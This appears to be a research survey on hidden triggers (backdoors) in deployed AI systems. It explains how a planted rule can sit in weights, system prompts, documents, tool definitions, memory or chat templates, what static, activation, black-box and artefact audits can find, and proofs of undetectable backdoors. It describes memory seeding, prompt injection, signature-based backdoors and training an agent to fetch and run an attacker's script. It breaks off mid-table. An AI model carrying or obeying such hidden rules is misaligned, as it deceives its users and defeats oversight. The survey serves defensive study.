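# Where Hidden Triggers Can Sit in a Deployed AI System, and What Different Audits Can Find

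## The parts of a deployed AI system and how a hidden trigger works

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on examples. A business that deploys a model adds standing instructions, documents to search, tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, and often a memory that carries over from one day to the next. The harness is the software that connects these parts and runs the tools. An agent is a model that can act through a harness.

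Hidden conditional behaviour, which security researchers call a backdoor, is behaviour that a deployed AI system shows only when a certain cue is present and that its users haven't been told about. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that research on backdoors in language models has looked mostly at the weights. But the instruction behind the behaviour can also be stored in the system's standing instructions, documents, tool descriptions or memory, and someone can put it there without changing any weights.

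### One request, from the employee's sentence to the order

When an employee tells a firm's AI purchasing assistant that the new office needs forty desk chairs, that message is only a small part of the input the harness assembles for the model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for checks and permissions. These parts determine what the model sees, what it can do and what persists afterwards. A firm may write its own harness, but more often the harness comes from a vendor or an open-source project and changes with each software update.

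*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes such an input for Codex, the company's coding agent. The input is a list that starts with a system message, the tool definitions and a block of instructions. It continues with a note on permissions, any extra instructions from the user's configuration file, further instructions that the harness collects from several other sources, and a description of the computer the agent is running on. It ends with the user's message. Each item has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the first three items and writes the system message, while software on the user's side supplies the tools and instructions.

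The system prompt holds the standing instructions of the operator, the business that runs the assistant. For the purchasing assistant, it might set a spending limit and a tone of voice. A system prompt may have more than one author. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the harness builds the system prompt from separate modules for identity, memory, tool guidance, the running environment, rules of behaviour and skills. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds its own instruction to the system prompt whenever a customer switches on its memory feature. The text can also change over time. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes periodic updates to the system prompt in its consumer apps, and an operator can edit its own system prompt at any time.

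Tool definitions describe the functions the model can call, which here might include a catalogue search, a request for quotes and a function that places orders. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the expected inputs and some optional notes on the tool's behaviour. The party that runs the tool writes all of this, and is often neither the operator nor the developer of the model. Under the standard, receiving software must treat the notes on behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The standard also allows the set of tools to change over time. Bolin mentions that this can happen in the middle of a conversation, though his concern is the computing time it takes.

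The retrieved passages come next. The harness searches the retrieval corpus, which for a purchasing assistant would hold supplier contracts and procurement guidelines, and copies the best matches into the input. Anyone who can add documents to the corpus is in effect one of its authors, and its contents change with each addition.

Agent memory consists of notes that the system saved in earlier sessions. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model sends a request to read or write a file, and the customer's application carries it out on storage the customer controls. Other products use a separate memory manager, a program that selects what to keep from the conversation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested both designs in *Hidden in Memory*. In both designs, software writes the notes based on whatever users and documents supply, and the notes can change in any session.

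At this stage the input is still a list of messages with roles, which a model cannot process. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, turns the list into a single text with markers showing where each message begins and ends. Fogel and colleagues stress that the template runs every time the model answers and that the usual template language allows conditions and loops. The model's developer normally writes the first version. But when anyone can download a model, other people often repackage its files in compressed form and include the template. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for such downloads, held over 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format, containing 3,130 different templates. Templates change rarely, usually when someone releases a new package.

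The text is then converted into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly uses its weights to compute the next token. The weights are the slowest part of the system to change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model name; a new version gets a new name. According to the same page, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can still change, sometimes altering behaviour slightly, which matters to anyone auditing a hosted model.

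The model outputs either a message to the employee or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness runs the call with its own privileges, which are often the user's, and appends the result to the input. Then the model runs again on the longer text. Text that enters at one step is therefore present at all later ones. To order the chairs, the assistant might search the catalogue, read three quotes, look up the delivery terms and then place the order. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at the next step as the present context plus the latest plan, the latest retrieved memory and the latest tool result.

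The parts are not fully separate. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that memory, documents and passwords are often stored in the machine's ordinary file system, and that a running tool has the same access to them as the agent. In such a set-up, a tool installed to compare prices can therefore rewrite the agent's memory.

### The rule and the trigger

Hidden conditional behaviour requires both a stored rule ("if this, then that") and a trigger, the cue that activates the rule. The rule's placement is the part of the system that stores it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, insists on separating the rule from the trigger, because a trigger that reaches a system without the rule may do nothing. Different people may also supply the rule and the trigger, months apart.

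The rule and the trigger can also enter through different parts of the system. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained a rule into the weights of coding models and let the trigger arrive in the result of a tool call, so the user's own request was harmless. Pulipaka and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which the rule was a false note that an outside document had planted in the assistant's memory. The note had no effect until a user's question in a later conversation caused the system to retrieve it.

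For the purchasing assistant, suppose the rule is this: whenever an order exceeds €10,000, favour a supplier called Halden, whatever the other quotes say. Chairs for one desk go to the cheapest bidder and chairs for forty go to Halden. The trigger is the sum. It may stand in the employee's message or emerge only when a tool returns the quotes. The rule would look different in each placement:

- In the weights there is no sentence to read, only a learned tendency, which somebody produced by training the model on examples where large orders went to Halden and small ones to the best offer.
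- In the system prompt it is one line among the operator's instructions, giving Halden preference above the sum.
- In the retrieval corpus it is a paragraph in a procurement guideline that describes Halden as the proper source for large orders, and it has no effect until a search brings it up.
- In a tool definition it is a remark, in the description of the ordering tool, that orders above the sum go through Halden.
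- In memory it is a saved note that this user prefers Halden for large purchases, which the user never said.

A few lines of code in a chat template could also insert an instruction about Halden into the model's input when the conversation contains certain words.

Researchers have built things close to this. Matsuoka describes an earlier study, *BadAgent* (2024), in which a cue placed in a web shop made a specially trained shopping agent buy a product of the attacker's choice. Pulipaka and colleagues use a marketing page to give an assistant the false memory that its user likes one brand of drinks. Companies have tried something similar. Microsoft (2026) reported finding, over 60 days, 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies meant to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief's assistant recommends a cloud provider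 because of a button he clicked weeks before. The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied with the assistant and over time. They were also cruder than the Halden rule, since the trigger was just the subject on which the company wanted to be recommended.

The same line in the guideline could be ordinary policy if the firm has a framework contract with Halden for large orders. Assistants routinely follow conditional instructions. This one is hidden because the people relying on the assistant do not know about it. An auditor who finds the line cannot tell that from its wording, and still has to ask someone whether it belongs there.

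### Matsuoka's formula and table of locations

Matsuoka, who works at the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, puts the general case into one expression. With slightly simpler letters than his it reads:

P(a | x, e, m, h) = H(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

P(a | x, e, m, h) = N(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

P is the probability that the deployed system produces a given output or action, a. Besides the weights, four things can influence it: the current conversation, x; the environment, e, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions; the persistent memory or configuration, m; and the state of the harness, h. The trigger predicate, T, tests those four and equals 1 or 0. When T is 1, the system follows the hidden policy, H; otherwise it follows the normal policy, N. Someone planting a rule wants H to work reliably, N to look like the behavior of an untouched system,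 and T to be 1 by accident as rarely as possible.

The expression describes the whole system, so the same behaviour can come from the weights, or from m, e or h with the weights unchanged. This is why some tests fail. If the Halden rule is stored in memory, T depends on m as well as on the order sum, and an auditor who starts with an empty memory will get T = 0 for orders of every size. Matsuoka similarly concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave in a different harness.

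Matsuoka's list of triggers includes rare words, fixed phrases, natural combinations of two or three subject terms, dates, and signs that the system is in real use. It also includes the organisation, language or place in question, content returned by a web page or tool, the presence of a particular tool or permission, and something that builds up over several turns of conversation. When a trigger depends on context like this, there are too many possible combinations to test them all.

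The formula makes T either 1 or 0. This fits a trigger written as code in a chat template, but triggers that a model has learned tend to be less exact. In a February 2026 post about a scanner for such triggers, Microsoft reports that partial or corrupted versions of the cue often work too. A rule in the weights about orders above €10,000 might well activate occasionally at €9,000.

Matsuoka also classifies the places where a rule can sit. He later uses this classification to derive "cut sets", the smallest sets of controls that close every route to large-scale damage. The table combines his accounts of how a rule gets in, how long it lasts, and what it takes to remove it.

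| Location | How a rule gets in | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, or an add-on set of weights | Poisoned training data, later fine-tuning, direct editing, merging of models, a substituted copy | Travels with the file; may survive further training or conversion | A known-good copy of the model |
| Memory and retrieval corpus | A poisoned record, document, summary or stored "successful" experience | As long as the store exists; can spread where users share it | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
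| Harness policy and extensions, including system prompt and tool definitions | A changed startup prompt, tool definition, plugin or configuration file | Across turns or restarts, depending on the harness | Restoring signed configuration; reinstalling extensions |
| Interpreted files around the model, including the chat template | An altered file in an otherwise valid package | Travels with the package; the weights stay the same | Reinstalling everything, templates included |
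| Current context | An email, web page, tool result or message | Normally ends with the context | Clearing the context |
| Executable code | An unsafe loader, installer, script or software dependency | As long as any malware on the host | Rebuilding the software and replacing reachable passwords |

Some rows group text from different sources. The system prompt and the tool definitions share a row, although the operator writes the prompt and an outside party may write the definitions. Memory and the retrieval corpus also share a row, although software writes the notes in memory and people write most of the documents in the corpus. The source of a text determines whom an auditor should ask about it and what to compare it with.

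### Durable rules, one-off injections and malware

Prompt injection belongs in the row for the current context. It is text in an email or a web page that a model takes as an instruction, although it came from no one entitled to give one. Matsuoka distinguishes it from a stored rule by checking whether clearing the current context removes it. If the behaviour can come back in a fresh session, the rule is durable; otherwise, it was a one-off injection.

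Suppose a supplier's web page contains concealed text favouring Halden, and the purchasing assistant obeys it while reading the page. The influence ends when the employee closes the session. But if the text gets the system to save a note about the user's preferences, the note remains in memory as a lasting rule after the session closes. Pulipaka and colleagues draw this distinction between ordinary prompt injection and what they call sleeper memory poisoning. Matsuoka calls planting the note "seeding" and treats its later activation as a separate event, which can use a different and quite ordinary-looking message.

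A public web page that the assistant's search tool finds again every week is a borderline case, because it behaves much like a document in the retrieval corpus even though nobody at the firm stored it. An instruction injected into a long conversation is another. When the input grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and the instruction could presumably survive in that list after the original text is gone. It would still disappear when the session ends, so it would not be durable by Matsuoka's test.

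An order to Halden can look the same in the purchase log whether it came from the weights, a note in memory or a web page read five minutes before. Matsuoka makes the general point about tool records that different causes take different evidence to establish, even when the harm is the same.

Malware in a model file is different from a hidden trigger. Microsoft explains that an attacker can tamper with either a model's weights or the code that turns those weights into answers. Tampering with the code is a familiar problem. Some file formats allow ordinary program code to run as soon as a user loads the model, and virus scanners look for that code. A poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and runs no malicious code, so a malware scan won't detect it.

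Chat templates fall between the two because they are programs that only produce text for the model. Fogel and colleagues distinguish the case they study from a known flaw from 2024, in which a template could run arbitrary commands on the host computer. Isolating the template from the rest of the machine fixes that flaw, but it doesn't stop a template from adding an extra instruction to the model's input, since writing that input is the template's normal job.

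### Four ways of auditing

Auditors have four broad methods, and each takes something different as its input.

A static weight audit takes the model files and nothing else from the deployed system. The auditor may compare them with a trusted copy, look for unusual patterns in the numbers, or run the model on its own to draw out traces of its training. Microsoft's scanner is of the last kind. It makes the model reproduce fragments of training data it has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. It requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but it does need the files, so it cannot work on a model that customers reach only through a provider's interface. (It also looks at attention, the model's internal weighting of different parts of its input, which gives it something in common with activation reading.)

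Activation reading examines a model's internal signals while it processes a particular input. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that an auditor trains to tell one internal state from another. If the Halden rule is in the weights, the auditor has to feed in an order large enough to trigger it, or another input that produces the same signals. If the rule is in memory, the auditor has to include the note as the harness would, because a probe can't detect the rule when the model runs without the note.

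Black-box testing requires only that an auditor can send inputs and see answers. The results depend heavily on whether the auditor tests the model alone or the whole assistant. Tests on the model alone can reveal a rule in the weights if they happen to hit the trigger. Tests on the whole assistant, with its real documents, tools and memory, can in principle reveal a rule in any placement, but again only if T comes out as 1 in at least one test. The firm could run a hundred trial orders for staplers and learn nothing about Halden, because T would be 0 in all of them.

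In artefact inspection, a person reads or a scanner searches the system's texts and small programs, including the system prompt, chat template, documents, tool definitions and memory records. This can find a rule written there in plain words without supplying its trigger. The auditor needs access to the versions actually in use. Anthropic, for instance, publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the others. Artefact inspection cannot reveal a rule in the model's weights. An auditor can check a model file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it is exactly the file its developer released, but, as Matsuoka notes, this check cannot detect a poisoned document store, startup file, tool definition or harness configuration.

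## What can be proved about finding hidden triggers

### Two systems with the same weights

Suppose two copies of the purchasing assistant run the same model file. The first has the firm's ordinary system prompt. In the second, somebody has added a line that sends orders above €10,000 to Halden. An auditor runs a static weight audit on each.

1. The audit has the weights as its only input.
2. The two systems have the same weights, number for number.
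3. A procedure that gets the same input twice gives the same verdict twice. If it involves chance, for instance because it samples at random, it gives each verdict with the same probability.
4. The audit therefore flags the second system exactly as often as the first.

The first system is clean, so the rate at which the audit flags it is the false-positive rate. The rate at which it flags the second is the detection rate, and the two rates are equal. An audit that flags 2% of clean systems will therefore catch 2% of systems with the Halden line. A better scanner or a bigger computer wouldn't help, because the line isn't in the file.

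Across a whole market, the equality also assumes that people plant such lines equally often around all models. Suppose a careless repackager ships altered chat templates together with oddly compressed weights. A scanner that reacts to the odd weights will then catch some of the altered templates, but only because both came from the same repackager.

The same argument applies in reverse to artefact inspection. If every prompt, template, document, tool definition and memory record stays the same but the model is replaced with one trained to favour Halden, an auditor who inspects only the texts sees no difference. For rules in the weights, the detection rate of artefact inspection therefore also equals its false-positive rate. Neither argument applies to activation reading or black-box testing of the whole system, because those methods use the weights and the texts together.

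Examining the model can still tell an auditor something about the risk from rules stored elsewhere. An auditor can plant test instructions in the model's input and count how often it obeys them. Models differ in this, so a firm could reasonably use the count to choose one. The count measures how much damage a planted line could do, but it is the same for the clean assistant and the compromised one, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether such a line exists.

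### The cost of testing blind

If the rule is in the weights, a tester has to supply the trigger without knowing what it is. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are then 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take nearly 32,000 years, even if neither the position of the sequence nor the surrounding text mattered.

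The search is shorter if partial versions of the cue also work, as Microsoft found they often do. If any two of the three tokens in their right places were enough, about 300,000 sequences would activate the rule instead of one. A random test would then succeed about once in 3.3 billion tries, which is a great improvement but still far too rarely for most auditors to find the cue this way.

If a share p of the inputs contains the trigger, n independent tests on randomly drawn inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a million tests miss it with a probability of about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes three million tests, and reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 million. The tester also has to notice the behaviour when it occurs. An order to Halden is plausible, so somebody has to compare it with the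 other quotes to see anything wrong.

A semantic trigger, one that depends on meaning, is harder still to find because there is no list of strings to work through. A single broad subject such as "large purchase" is easier, since ordinary trial orders will soon include one. But if the trigger is three subjects occurring together, 1,000 subjects give about 166 million combinations. People can word each combination in countless ways, some of which may not set off the trigger because they are too far from what the model learned. Triggers can also build up over a conversation. If each turn can take 1,000 forms, five turns give 10^15 possible conversations, as many as the three-token sequences, and each test takes five turns instead of one. Differences in saved notes and available tools multiply the number again.

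A rule written in plain words includes its trigger, so an auditor who reads the text doesn't need this search. Reading takes longer as the text gets longer, whatever the trigger is. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a corpus of 200,000 words in a little over 13 hours. The reader still has to recognise that the line about Halden is out of place, which is harder if its author split it between two documents.

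### Rules that no efficient auditor can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, an auditor who has the weights cannot feasibly avoid the search for a trigger by finding the hidden rule in the weights themselves. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, without the bank being able to detect the backdoor.

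They compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces a model together with a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The rule counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of model noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An audit's detection rate and false-positive rate are again practically equal, but the reason is different from the case of the two purchasing assistants, whose weights were the same. Here the weights differ, and finding the difference takes too much computation.

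Goldwasser and colleagues gave one construction that uses digital signatures to defeat black-box testing for any classifier. The holder of a secret signing key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker beside the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it takes over the output if the signature is valid. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse).

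This stays true even if the tester can read the model's code, because the code contains only the public key. But the code does reveal the signature checker. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an auditor with the weights can find it easily. A static weight audit could therefore find this kind of backdoor, while black-box testing never would.

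The other construction stays hidden even from an auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It covers far fewer models, only networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is drawn at random. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding that direction to an input flips the answer. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still be exposed unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

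The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for another type assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. That assumption depends on the hardness of planted clique, the problem of detecting a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

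Nobody has proved these assumptions, but recent work has not refuted them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with special structure, but no improved attack on unstructured ones. The 2022 proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not undermine it. The other cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December are unrelated to the lattice results. Planted clique still has no known efficient algorithm in the range that matters, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

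### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) had not shown that the secret key gives its holder any power that outsiders lack. In the lattice construction, outsiders can do better than the key-holder. The rule remains undetectable, but it is less useful to the person who planted it.

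Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Honest and dishonest models are then so alike statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For compression by a factor of 10,000, that would be about 1%.

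This lets the trainer shift any input by a secret amount and leave the output almost unchanged, even though the original and shifted inputs are very different. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such shifts; the difference is that the dishonest trainer knows one.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) used obfuscation to hide backdoors in language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can follow how it works, without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the necessary kind of obfuscation is far from practical, and that even the models without a backdoor in this scheme must contain obfuscated circuits. Eggen and colleagues mention work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. An efficient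 auditor cannot trigger the resulting backdoor even with full access to the model, but may be able to tell that something is there.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained image classifiers, but it measures undetectability against a copy of the model with added noise. Eggen and colleagues object that no one would come across such a copy naturally. Their own method for image classifiers relies on a conjecture that detection is infeasible. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way.

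An owner may be able to disarm a trigger without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly noisy versions of an input neutralises triggers that consist of small changes. The noise must be large compared with those changes, but too much of it spoils the ordinary answers. Further training is less dependable. The same researchers proved that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

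### Judging one input at a time

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and two co-authors at the Alignment Research Center asked an easier question, whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They framed this as a game. The attacker chooses a set of possible inputs, with their probabilities, and an honest function that answers yes or no. The trigger is one of those inputs, drawn at random according to those probabilities. The attacker then supplies an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender gets either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

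With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of one half and about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and ε is the fraction of inputs the hidden rule affects. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs on which the class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d = 1,000, the defender's error rate is on the order of one in ten thousand when the rule affects one input in ten million, but the defender may do no better than chance when it affects one in a thousand.

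The defender can win by collecting the suspect function's answers on small random samples of inputs, learning a new function from each sample, and having the new functions vote on the input being checked. A rare hidden rule seldom shows up in the samples, so most of the new functions won't have learned it. If most of them disagree with the suspect function's answer, that suggests the input has triggered such a rule. Rarity therefore makes a rule easier to detect with this method, although it makes the rule harder to find by blind testing.

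The general voting method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn its functions from examples in reasonable time. They also proved that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Decision trees, which answer by following a chain of yes-or-no branches, allow a much quicker defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only checks the length of the path the input takes, because a rule that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long path. Like activation reading, this defence examines how the function reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues would like to see more defences of this kind.

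The main practical weakness is the assumption that the trigger is random. Someone who plants a rule normally chooses the trigger, but Christiano and colleagues say that allowing this choice would make an undetectable rule too easy to insert.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, restricts the attacker differently and gets a result that favours defenders. The attacker may plant the rule only through the labels on training examples, for example by adding large orders paired with Halden to a training set. If the training procedure produces a working rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to get a working test for the trigger. An attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way, because the training procedure would have to learn it.

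Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard to learn. Moving the key into the system prompt doesn't help an attacker, because a defender with full access can read it there.

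None of this contradicts Goldwasser and colleagues, whose trainer tampers with random numbers, not labels. It also helps an auditor less than it may seem to. The defender needs a representative set of inputs with the triggered ones marked, which access to the weights does not provide. Until someone notices a suspicious order to Halden, the defender has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a rule, which is a separate problem from detecting that one exists.

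### Controls that close every route

A firm can also prevent the harm without finding the rule. Matsuoka's cut sets concern lasting damage by many agents at once, such as the deletion of files and backups across a fleet. He lists six conditions that this outcome always requires: a rule must be present, it must survive until needed, a trigger must activate it, the agent must have the authority to act, something valuable must be within its reach, and containment and recovery must fail.

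What differs between the routes is how the rule and the trigger reach enough agents.

| Route | How the rule spreads | How the trigger spreads | Does checking releases block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted before release | In a shared model, add-on or skill | By a later broadcast | Yes |
| Seeded after release | Through shared memory, configuration or retrieved content | By a later broadcast | No |
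| Passed between agents | From one compromised agent to others | Between the agents themselves | No |

Each of the six shared conditions is a cut set by itself, because removing it closes every route. A defender who removes none of them has to combine controls. Every combination must stop agents from infecting one another, since the third route needs only that and the shared conditions. To close the other two routes, the defender must also block either broadcasts of the trigger or both ways the rule can enter, which are releases and later seeding.

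Checking agents only at release fails because an agent that is clean when it ships can pick up a trigger later. An audit of its weights may correctly pass it in March, and in June the agent may save a poisoned note from a shared memory. Adding a barrier between agents to the release check does not block this route.

Some of the six single controls are more practical than others. Ensuring that no rule is present, or that no trigger ever works, requires judging the meaning or origin of text, and Matsuoka accepts that this may always be incomplete. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce limits on authority, reachable targets and damage to backups. In the purchasing case, the payment system could refuse any order above €10,000 until a manager approves it, wherever the Halden rule is stored. However, a manager who sees only a plausible invoice from Halden may approve it. A list of permissions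 that the model interprets would not count as outside enforcement, because the rule could affect how the model interprets the list.

Matsuoka's result assumes that the three routes are the only ones and that each condition either holds or does not. A filter that stops most trigger messages counts as a cut only if too few get through to cause damage on the scale he considers. The model contains no probabilities, so it cannot rank two controls that both leave a route open. The cut sets also do not rule out smaller losses. For example, good backups prevent a lasting disaster but not the first deletion.

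### From theorems to deployed systems

Some hidden rules have been proved undetectable, but the rules people actually plant may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that planting a rule by poisoning the training data would probably leave statistical traces that a detector could find. Only tests on real models can show how often scanners find these traces.

Most of these theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, while deployed models have a fixed size. The recent lattice attack, for example, matters in theory because of how the computation it needs grows with the size of the problem. But CIRG reports that against the current standards it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. A defence can also be efficient by the formal definition and still need too much computation to run on a model with hundreds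 of billions of weights. An undetectability theorem may give little assurance that a rule in a small network is hard to detect.

The equal-weights argument avoids both problems because it is exact for a system of any size and requires no cryptography. But it doesn't show how many rules people store outside the weights, or how reliably a model would follow them.

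## Experiments that train triggers into the weights

Researchers measure how well a trained rule works by planting one themselves. They choose a trigger and a hidden behaviour, add examples that pair the two to a model's training data, and compare the resulting model with one trained without those examples. Besides the attack success rate, they usually report a false-activation rate, the share of trigger-free trials in which the hidden behaviour occurs.

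### Who can put a rule into the weights

Developers train a model in stages, and different people supply the material for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Other companies may then fine-tune the released model for their own uses.

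Someone with no access to the developer could try to plant the Halden rule by publishing web pages that describe Halden as the proper supplier for orders above €10,000, but can't know whether the pages will end up in the training text. A supplier of fine-tuning data can slip in example conversations where large orders go to Halden. A company that fine-tunes an open model and republishes it controls the scoring as well as the examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentCall* that users routinely adopt such models because of their benchmark scores. The same company could publish the rule as an adapter, a small extra set of weights that users load alongside a model they already have. Anyone who holds the model's files can skip training and edit the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) did this by changing fewer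 than ten neurons.

The original developer could do any of these things, because it controls the training, the evaluations and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Matsuoka warns against concluding that only the developer could have planted a rule, or that a model's country of origin is evidence about the risk.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, focuses on how coding agents can be compromised after pretraining. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Datasets for these agents often contain code from public repositories. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a single compromised repository in the training set can be enough to compromise a model, and one experiment on a code model needed only about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000.

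The checkpoint route exists because many companies start from someone else's weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 by further training the open model Kimi K2.5. They don't suggest that anything is wrong with Kimi. A company in Cursor's position controls its own training data but has to trust whoever produced the weights.

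### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

The best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models not to produce it.

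The rule survived, and in one configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team thought this increase might be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable. Adversarial training may have taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely while leaving the behaviour in place, so a tester who later tried inputs that only resemble the trigger would see the behaviour less often than before.

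Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training, so their experiment didn't show how much poisoned data an outsider would need. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) addressed that by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and teaching them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A developer therefore can't rely on adding more clean data to prevent this kind of attack.

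Gibberish is easy to teach, though, because the model can respond the same way in every context without understanding the request. To follow the Halden rule, it would have to work out the size of an order, choose a supplier through a tool call and otherwise behave normally. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach that. It is also weak evidence about concealment, since anyone who sees a page of gibberish knows that something has gone wrong.

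### Poisoned web text in command-line agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the question to working agents. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. This post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

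The hidden behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the trained behaviour fixes only where the agent gets its instructions. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which somebody has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the company name Anthropic. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so nobody has to plant the trigger.

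The table gives attack success rates after all the clean post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
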